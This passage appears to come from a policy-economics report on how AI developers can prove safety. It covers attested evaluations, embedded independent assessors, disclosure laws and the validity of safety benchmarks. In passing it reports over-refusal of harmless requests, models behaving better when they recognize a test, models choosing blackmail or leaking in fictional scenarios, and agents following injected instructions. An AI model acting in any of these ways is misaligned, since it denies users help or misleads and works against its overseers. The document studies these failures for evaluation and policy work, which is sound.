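4. A security chip signs a statement linking the score to the two hashes, using a secret key that nobody can extract. The statement then goes into a public log.
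5. When people later use the model in another sealed area, they receive signed confirmation that the reply came from the model that earned that score.

This would turn "our model scored 90 on this test" from a claim into hard evidence. Because the signed statement covers the test code and data, it would also supply many of the details that Reuel and colleagues found missing from published results. If developers had to run a test only this way, the log would show how many attempts they had made, which readers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard couldn't tell.

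The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests of 500 questions each on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the sealed area, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expect graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal amount.

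The model also had to be compressed to fit in memory. The system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may behave differently. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly in the sealed area, while the uncompressed one answered 59% correctly on the graphics chip. A developer that had only the compressed version certified would be asking the regulator to assume that the difference didn't matter.

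Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would reduce the risk of a false certificate but increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model or the test.

The hardware can certify that a score is genuine, but not that the test was a good one. If a model recognizes a test and behaves unusually well, the chip will still certify the score, much as an official laboratory could have certified Volkswagen's emissions readings.

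### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues call this an *embedded assessment*. Nuclear plants, banks and food producers already have inspectors on site. AI evaluators would see internal systems, read documents and speak to staff, so they could check some of the softer evidence that they can't get by testing through an API.

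There had been two short trials. The first was METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. In the second, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

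On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive information. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

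METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

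Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show what this access added. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. A customer in Grossman's model would have guessed from the public wording that the figure was close to 2. Most readers are less suspicious, but METR was able to give them the number.

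OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four bodies, each with its own task.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | The first phase covers a single training run |
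| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyze the inside of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026) sets out many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but says the access falls short of what OpenAI promised in September. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees about its own access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, selected internal tests, safety case documents and many transcripts, and states that this isn't comparable to an employee's access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

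Von Arx complained to NPR that only two of the four bodies seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and added that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation either.

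The publication rules matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Transluce will likewise report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential.

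These rights address the problem in Dye's model, where outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is withholding anything. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement knows there was something to confirm, but not why the company declined. It might be protecting a trade secret, which all these agreements allow, so a gap in a report is only limited evidence that the company is hiding a problem.

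None of the published terms guarantees that a regulator will see the missing evidence. Transluce's complete findings, for example, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator that relies on the public reports gets the opinion of people who saw the evidence, which is better than the developer's own word but isn't hard evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend going further, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious unresolved concerns to the government.

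### What the law requires developers to show

Most legal duties concern documents and procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also protect employees who raise concerns.

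The law comes closest to requiring results when a large developer releases a new model. The developer must then publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

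SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Milgrom suggested that truth-in-advertising laws could keep a salesman honest, and this rule could do something similar for safety claims. The rule works only if someone can discover that a claim is false. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a third party to determine whether a model was safe. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure instead. A developer can therefore comply by documenting its own assessment, even if no outsider could check the underlying claim.

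New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, according to the clause Charnock and colleagues quote. So an auditor could confirm that a developer had published and followed its framework without deciding whether the framework made anyone safer.

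The European Union asks for more evidence about the models themselves. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. Following the voluntary code is one way to comply. The code sets procedures for independent evaluation and reporting to the AI Office. It also sets a requirement about results, that signatories must judge a model's risks acceptable before release, but signatories largely set the criteria themselves.

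The United States has no comparable federal law. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article on the news site Transformer, compared three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to stop dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, so they would have to satisfy an official about the model as well as file the right documents. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give a regulator direct access to evidence that the public versions of METR's reports leave out. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

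## Does effort move from unmeasured to measured safety in practice?

Researchers can tell whether a reward for proof draws effort away from other work only if they observe the other work too. They have done this in a few industries, and they usually find that the measured part improves, while the unmeasured part sometimes gets worse and sometimes only falls behind. There is less evidence about AI developers, and most of it is indirect.

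In the three industries described below, a government or testing organization decided what to publish. These industries are therefore better tests of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks than of voluntary disclosure, and applying their results to AI is an inference.

### Nursing homes

In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, began publishing some quality scores for nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes then improved on the aspects of care the agency reported and got worse on the others. Demand became sensitive to changes in the published scores, which gave homes a reason to raise them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that they moved effort from unreported to reported care.

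Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, uses the policy's staggered introduction. The agency introduced the policy in six states in April 2002 and in the rest in November. Inspectors visited homes in every state throughout the year. They check about 190 aspects of each home and issue a citation for each aspect that falls below the minimum standard. Lu compared homes inspected before and after April, in the six states and elsewhere, using a sample of 5,434 homes.

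| What Lu measured | Change after publication began |
|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems (published) | Down about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6% |
| Residents confined to bed (published) | Down |
| Three other published scores | No clear change |
| Citations for unpublished aspects of care | No clear change |
| Citations for quality of life and administration (unpublished) | Up |
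| All citations | Up 1.2 per inspection |

Some unpublished aspects of care did not get worse. Lu suggests that they involve much the same work as the published ones, so they gained about as much from the extra attention as they lost in staff time. Quality of life and administration overlapped less with the published scores and mostly lost staff time. The two-effort model predicts the same difference between work that supports the measured task and work that competes with it.

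Nursing homes supply many of the scores themselves. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found substantial underreporting on some of the measures the government publishes today. If homes did the same in 2002, part of the reported improvement wasn't real. Underreporting wouldn't explain the extra citations, which came from state inspectors, but inspectors in the six states could have become stricter at the same time. The comparison also covers no more than six months after publication began.

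Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because the published aspects of quality may be the ones that matter most to residents' health. The study is good evidence that effort moved, but not that too much of it did.

Nonprofit homes shifted their effort as much as for-profit ones did, even though they had fewer citations overall. *Ownership and quality in markets with asymmetric information (2012)* likewise found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality, especially where residents and families would struggle to notice. If nonprofits have a larger stake of their own in quality, both findings fit the two-effort model, in which a larger stake increases uncheckable work but doesn't change how much of it a given reward displaces. An AI developer that sincerely cares about safety might do more uncheckable work than its rivals but still cut it by as much when a regulator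 starts rewarding proof.

### Surgeons' report cards

Lu found no sign that nursing homes had started choosing healthier residents, but heart surgeons had more opportunity to choose their patients. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than a state database records.

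Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients need a bypass. Of the 80 healthier ones, 2% die after surgery. Of the 20 sicker ones, 12% die after surgery, but 20% die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, four patients die on average and the published death rate is 4%. If they turn away the sicker patients, and the state's adjustment misses the difference, the published rate halves to 2%. But average deaths among the 100 patients rise by 40%, to 5.6, because four of those turned away also die.

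To detect this, researchers need a group of patients that surgeons can't select. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied people who had just had a heart attack. Those who survive the first moments are generally admitted as emergencies, almost always to the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons have little influence over who is in the group. The researchers followed about 1.8 million elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 and compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

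After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Their chance of getting a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 points from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point from 5.5%. Deaths among sicker patients rose clearly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

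The report cards also did some good. More of the sickest patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other researchers reached a much more favorable verdict. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, cites a finding by Hannan and colleagues that New York's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, and that the best, middling and worst performers all improved. Dranove and colleagues also found a decline when they looked only at patients who had a bypass, with deaths within a year falling by about one percentage point. They argue that this happened because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

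Both sides may be partly right, since surgeons could have become both more careful and more selective. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, though other surveys found little effect. Heart attack patients make up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the harm to them doesn't show how the others fared. The data also end four years after New York's first report, too soon to show whether weaker surgeons improved or left the field.

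AI developers can turn away hard cases too, by training a model to refuse any request that might lead to a bad score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model refuses harmless ones. A nurse asking about lethal doses would then be turned away, like the sicker heart patients. Here researchers can measure the side effect because they built tests for it.

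### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that rates cars, introduced a difficult new test in 2012. A car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

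IIHS engineers then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the worst performer, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. Some of the SUVs looked the same on both sides, so a visual inspection wouldn't have revealed the difference.

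The steering wheel and pedals need supports that also strengthen the driver's side, so a small gap would exist anyway. But IIHS also tried an older, easier test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. It ran this test on the passenger's side of two of the seven SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well. In countries where people drive on the left, testers run the older test on the other side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to do well on both sides. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and only on the driver's side. Two cars are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that manufacturers put protection where somebody would test it.

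It is less clear that manufacturers put too much effort into the driver's side. Every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger, so a planner would also strengthen the driver's side first. IIHS says it encouraged manufacturers to do so if that let them improve more cars sooner. The study also has no passenger-side results from before 2012, so passengers may have been no worse off than before. In that case, manufacturers would have added effort on the measured side without taking it from the other.

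The gap narrowed after IIHS began testing both sides in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round. These were different models from the seven in the 2016 study, so the comparison is rough.

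IIHS could fix the problem by running its existing test on the other side of the car, but a regulator worried about a developer's safety culture has no such test to add.

### What AI developers reveal about their spending

A similar study of AI developers would need several years of records showing how each company divided its staff, money and computing power among different kinds of safety work. Very little of this data is public. Even Anthropic's one-week estimate of how much research compute went to safety doesn't separate work that the company could prove from work that it couldn't.

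Counting developers' published safety papers by topic would be a poor substitute for measuring their effort directly. A company decides what to publish, and a project with a clear numerical result is easier to write up than one that changed how engineers think about a risk. The count could therefore lean towards measurable work even if the company's effort didn't. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a related point about research in general in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that some harms are easier to measure than others, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will tend to act on the measurable ones.

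Researchers have learned more about the measures themselves. This matters because a developer that improves its score on a poor measure of safety may not have made anyone safer.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

*Safetywashing (2024)* compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. On many of the benchmarks, models scored higher because they were more capable or because their developers had used more computing power to train them. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to, and earn a reward for safety work without doing any.

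A later study by Desai and colleagues complicates this picture. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same thing ranked the models in the same order. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly did, but tests of the same kind of safety often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests was often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind.

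One of their examples, a social bias test called BBQ, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model.

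The scoring method also mattered. Two benchmarks that both used an AI model to grade free-form answers were more likely to agree than two designed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, and good tests of each would then disagree.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks. The 18 models that completed all three tests came out in 2024 or 2025. The table gives the ranks of three of them, where 1 is the safest. The R-Judge rank is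 based on the share of harmless records that the model called harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 6 (tied) | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6 | 1 | 13 |

Each of these models is the safest of the 18 on one test. A developer that could choose which result to publish could make Llama-3.1-8B look like the safest model in the group, although it came last or next to last on the other two tests. Its good result on AgentHarm may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the scoring counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempted it and failed.

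R-Judge's official score has a different flaw. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labeled every record "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its score would be

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower than that, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer rewarded for this score would do better to make its model label more records unsafe than to make it better at telling the two apart.

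Wang and colleagues found that the relationship between capability and safety scores varied by test. More knowledgeable models were better at completing ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, where the correlation between knowledge and safe behavior was −0.44, weakening to −0.16 when the researchers included more models. Knowledge had almost no relationship to how well the original models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

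They also found that one benchmark, AgentHarm, seems to measure something real. After adjusting for knowledge, models that did well on it also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 among 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model will help with something harmful, so AgentHarm is evidence about that behavior and not about safety in general. The samples are also small, and an earlier result disappeared when more models were added. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict strongly with only seven models, but the relationship vanished with 18.

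Broader reviews suggest these problems are common. *Measuring what Matters (2025)* examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them not specifically about safety, and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in how it defined, tested or interpreted what it measured. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that their designers have largely overlooked methods for measuring risk that safety engineers developed over decades.

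So a regulator that rewards benchmark scores may face a worse problem than the nursing-home agency did. Having fewer residents with bladder problems is an improvement in itself, even if something else gets worse, but a higher score on a weak safety benchmark may not be.

### When measurable work becomes cheaper

Developers might favor measurable safety work even if no regulator asked for proof, because that work may be easier to automate and so may become cheaper sooner than other safety work. When a failure can be scored, an AI agent can try a method, check whether the score improves and try again. It has no such score to guide it when deciding which research is worth doing.

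Suppose a company has ten safety researchers. Five work on measurable failures and five on problems nobody can measure, and each produces one unit of useful work a month. AI agents then raise the output of each researcher working on measurable failures to five units. If both kinds of work are equally valuable per unit, moving one more person to measurable failures gains five units a month and loses one. The company will keep moving people until the remaining measurable failures are hardly worth fixing.

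Effort could also shift the other way. If the company had only five units of measurable work to do, one researcher could now finish it with the agents' help, and nine would be free for everything else. The direction depends on how much measurable work is still worth doing and whether managers reassign the researchers no longer needed for it.

A company can be right to move towards work that its agents have made easier. A planner with the same agents would also do more of that work, so the first best would change too. The company over-invests only if it does more of it than the planner would, which might happen because it overestimates what the work achieves. If four of the five units are improvements in a score that don't make the model any safer, moving a researcher gains one real unit and loses another. The benchmark studies give some reason to worry about this, since an agent that optimizes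 a score will also exploit the score's flaws.

An interpretability team might stop trying to explain a whole model and turn to tools that detect particular problems because work on the tools is progressing faster. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company made the change for that reason or in response to a regulator.

This would look like a move towards work with visible results. A team might make it to impress a regulator, or because it cared only about safety and expected powerful AI soon. The change might not make the company's safety easier to prove, since a full explanation of a model would be about the best evidence a developer could offer that the model had no hidden objective. The team would be giving up a distant chance of that very hard evidence in favour of tools that provide softer evidence but that it could use now.

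### How could anyone tell disclosure from cost?

Developers will do more measurable work whether they are responding to disclosure or to lower costs, but they will choose different projects. A developer that wants to impress a regulator will put more effort into whatever it has to report, even if that work has not become cheaper, while one responding to costs will put more effort into whatever has become cheaper, even if nobody outside the company will see it. Telling the two apart requires records of staff time and compute for each project, and the dates on which reporting rules and research tools changed.

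The nursing-home study worked because the agency introduced its policy in some states before others, while the cost of care presumably changed similarly everywhere. AI law offers a few similar opportunities. California's SB 53 applies only above a training-compute threshold, so researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect. But such companies are few, they differ in many other ways, and those below the threshold may expect to cross it.

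Researchers could also compare how companies behave when they must publish test results and when the results stay private. Running a test costs the same either way, so a difference in behavior would suggest that disclosure caused it. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that studies of medical report cards have found both better quality and more selection of patients when the results were public. Researchers could make a similar comparison if a developer published some results and gave others only to a regulator, though the developer may also want to impress the regulator.

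Outsiders could also measure the neglected work without warning. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a study of Chinese factory workers who could earn a bonus for producing more. They hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge, and found that workers had traded quality for quantity. The effect was statistically significant only among workers with flat-rate base pay. Workers on piece rates already had a reason to hurry, which may be why the bonus affected them less.

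For AI, an independent laboratory could keep a private set of tests for failures that appear on no regulator's list and run them on each new model. If models kept improving on the published tests but stalled or got worse on the private ones after a reporting rule took effect, that would suggest developers were neglecting what they didn't have to show. The laboratory wouldn't need to see developers' budgets. But it could test only for failures that somebody knows how to detect, so it wouldn't learn whether engineers had stopped raising doubts in meetings.

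## Would mandatory disclosure, outside assessors or liability correct the bias?

The bias towards provable safety work has two causes. A developer can gamble on a measure whose results it can prove, then hide those results if the measure fails. It also earns no credit for work that leaves no proof. Mandatory disclosure and outside assessors mainly stop developers from hiding failures, while liability can reward work that leaves no proof. Most of the theory concerns product safety, sales and company managers, so applying it to AI developers is again an inference.

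### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

In the example of F and G, a duty to disclose led developers back to the better measure, but they received the evidence about G without having to look for it. If a developer has to look for evidence, it may choose not to because it would have to disclose what it finds.

Suppose a system's safety level is equally likely to be 100 or 0. The developer can pay for a test to find out which, but it cares only about the regulator's estimate. If it must disclose the result, that estimate will be 100 or 0 with equal chance. The average is 50, the same as without a test, so the test isn't worth running even if it costs very little. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*, use a similar two-outcome example to explain a 1994 model by the legal economist Steven Shavell.

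If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that passes can show the result and one that fails can stay silent. Let *s* be the regulator's estimate of a silent developer. Testing then raises the regulator's average estimate of a developer by ½(100 − *s*), which is always more than zero. Suppose the cost of testing varies evenly across developers from 0 to 100 points. In equilibrium, about 29% of them test. Half of those pass and disclose the result. The other half fail and stay silent, and the regulator can't distinguish them from the 71% who never tested, so it rates all silent developers at 41.

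*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

| Rule | Developers who test | Typical error in the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 29% | 46 points |
| Mandatory disclosure, and nobody tests | 0% | 50 points |
| Mandatory disclosure, and the same developers test anyway | 29% | 42 points |

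For any given set of tests, the mandate is better because it reveals the failures and stops the regulator from underrating developers that never tested. But developers may run fewer tests under a mandate. In this example, the regulator's estimates are more accurate under the mandate if at least 17% of developers still test.

AI developers would probably still run many safety tests if they had to disclose the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms have some reason to test even under a mandate, because they can set a better price once they know how risky their product is. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth half as much to the firm as it is to society. AI developers also need to know whether their models work, and many of the tests they use to find out also reveal dangers. Mandatory disclosure should most strongly deter tests with no commercial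 use, such as a search for a rare failure that customers would never notice.

Shavell worried about the opposite problem in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), that voluntary disclosure makes sellers investigate too much. He distinguished information that can raise the value of what is for sale from mere foreknowledge, which cannot. Testing in the example so far is foreknowledge, because it sorts the systems without making any of them safer.

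Now suppose a developer that finds a flaw can fix it for free, but only well enough to raise the system from 0 to 20. Testing then raises average safety from 50 to 60, so a planner who values testing only for the repairs would run any test that costs less than 10 points. Under a mandate the developer also gains exactly 10, so it runs the same tests as the planner. Under voluntary disclosure it gains at least 25, so it runs some tests that cost more than they are worth. It may also skip the repair, because while silent developers are rated at about 41, a developer that cares only about its rating does better to hide a failure than to fix it and disclose a 20.

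Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell are less definite, partly because they count a benefit that sellers can't fully collect, the better buying decisions of customers who know a product's risk. Similarly, if a test result leads a regulator to stop a dangerous AI release, most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer, so a developer under a disclosure mandate will probably test too little.

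Developers also have some idea of how safe their system is before they test it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the first best when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Suppose half of all developers have good reason to think their system is 80% likely to be safe, and the other half only 20%. Disclosure is mandatory, and testing costs the equivalent of 10 points in the regulator's rating. The confident developers test, because otherwise the regulator would group them with the rest. The others don't, and the regulator rates them at 20. That rating is correct on average, but the developers most likely to find a problem don't test.

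### Can the regulator require the tests as well?

Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate. Real testing rules are much narrower. US bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a certain flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

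A duty to test therefore answers the objection for any danger the regulator can name, because a developer can't avoid learning the result of a test it has to run. For other dangers, the duty to disclose still gives the developer a reason not to look, and new AI systems are likely to have more dangers of this kind than bicycles do.

The regulator can do more to encourage testing through its approval decisions. Suppose approval is worth 40 points to a developer, and the regulator approves any system it rates at 60 or above. An untested system is rated at 50, so it isn't approved. A test brings approval half the time, so it is worth 20 points to the developer even if disclosure is mandatory. If the regulator instead approved everything rated at 40 or above, the untested system would already qualify, and a test under mandatory disclosure would lose the developer 20 points on average. A mandate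 is therefore much less likely to discourage testing where developers need evidence to get approval than where they can release a model without any. However, the higher bar keeps some safe systems off the market, because their developers would have to spend more than 20 points on the test.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, find that watching whether developers test can backfire on a regulator when testing is optional. If the regulator can see that a developer ran no test, it has no reason to suspect a hidden failure and rates the developer at 50, so the developer can safely avoid testing. If the regulator can't see whether a developer tested, it is suspicious of silence, and the developer is tempted to test in the hope of a good result. In their model, the party that receives the evidence is never better off watching. This conclusion doesn't carry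 over to tests that the regulator requires, because the regulator has to know that they took place.

Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that the regulator can benefit when developers have to pay a small fee to certify their evidence. If certification were free, unraveling would lead developers to disclose everything, so voluntary disclosure would work just like a mandate and developers would have no reason to pay for evidence. A small fee lets them withhold disappointing results, which makes it worth looking for good ones, but a large fee deters them altogether. Even when evidence is very cheap, the developer in this model learns only whether its result is good enough to certify, so the regulator receives either a pass or no evidence.

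Any law would need a way to catch developers that break it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has information about its product's risks. They note that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which private auditors can't. For AI, protecting whistleblowers and keeping records that staff can't secretly delete would help.

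A duty to disclose can also lead companies to disclose too much. Grossman observed that US law requires companies issuing new shares to disclose every material fact. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue over whatever the company left out, so companies disclose an enormous amount to protect themselves. Readers then struggle to find what matters, and the disclosures may no longer reveal the company's quality. A regulator could require specific results in a standard form, and keep the general duty to disclose for known defects that no form covers.

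Mandatory disclosure does not help with work that leaves no evidence. In the model of two kinds of effort, the regulator already sees all the checkable work, so a duty to disclose would not change any of the figures.

### An outsider who can show the bad news

An outsider with its own evidence can expose failures that the developer would hide. Ben-Porath and colleagues study this by adding a challenger, such as a politician's election rival, who wants the observer to think badly of the agent's project. The challenger sometimes gets hard evidence of the outcome, and then reveals failures and hides successes.

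In the earlier example, the developer chooses between a project worth exactly 4 and a gamble worth 6 or 0. It has no stake of its own, it has evidence half the time, and the regulator expects it to choose the sure project. If it secretly gambles, the regulator's estimate averages 4.5, which is more than the 4 it would get from the sure project. If a challenger has evidence a quarter of the time, it reveals some failures and the average falls to 4. If the challenger has evidence half the time, the average falls to 3.5, and the developer does better with the sure project.

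The next table shows how bad the worst equilibrium can be across all sets of projects, as a share of the first best. As before, the developer has no stake of its own and has evidence half the time. The middle column uses Ben-Porath and colleagues' formula. The last column adapts it to a neutral assessor, which reports whatever it finds, good or bad, and whose chance of finding evidence doesn't depend on the developer's.

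| Chance that the outsider has evidence | Worst case with an opponent | Worst case with a neutral assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% |
| 75% | 67% | 93% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

When the developer and its opponent are equally likely to have evidence, the developer chooses the best project, because its chance to hide failures balances the opponent's chance to hide successes. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that adding an opponent is partly like increasing the developer's own stake. An opponent that has evidence a quarter of the time makes a developer that cares only about appearances behave as if its own stake were 0.25, and also reduces the developer's advantage in evidence. The result is the same even if the two share a source and the opponent has evidence only when the developer does, as long as each has it equally often overall.

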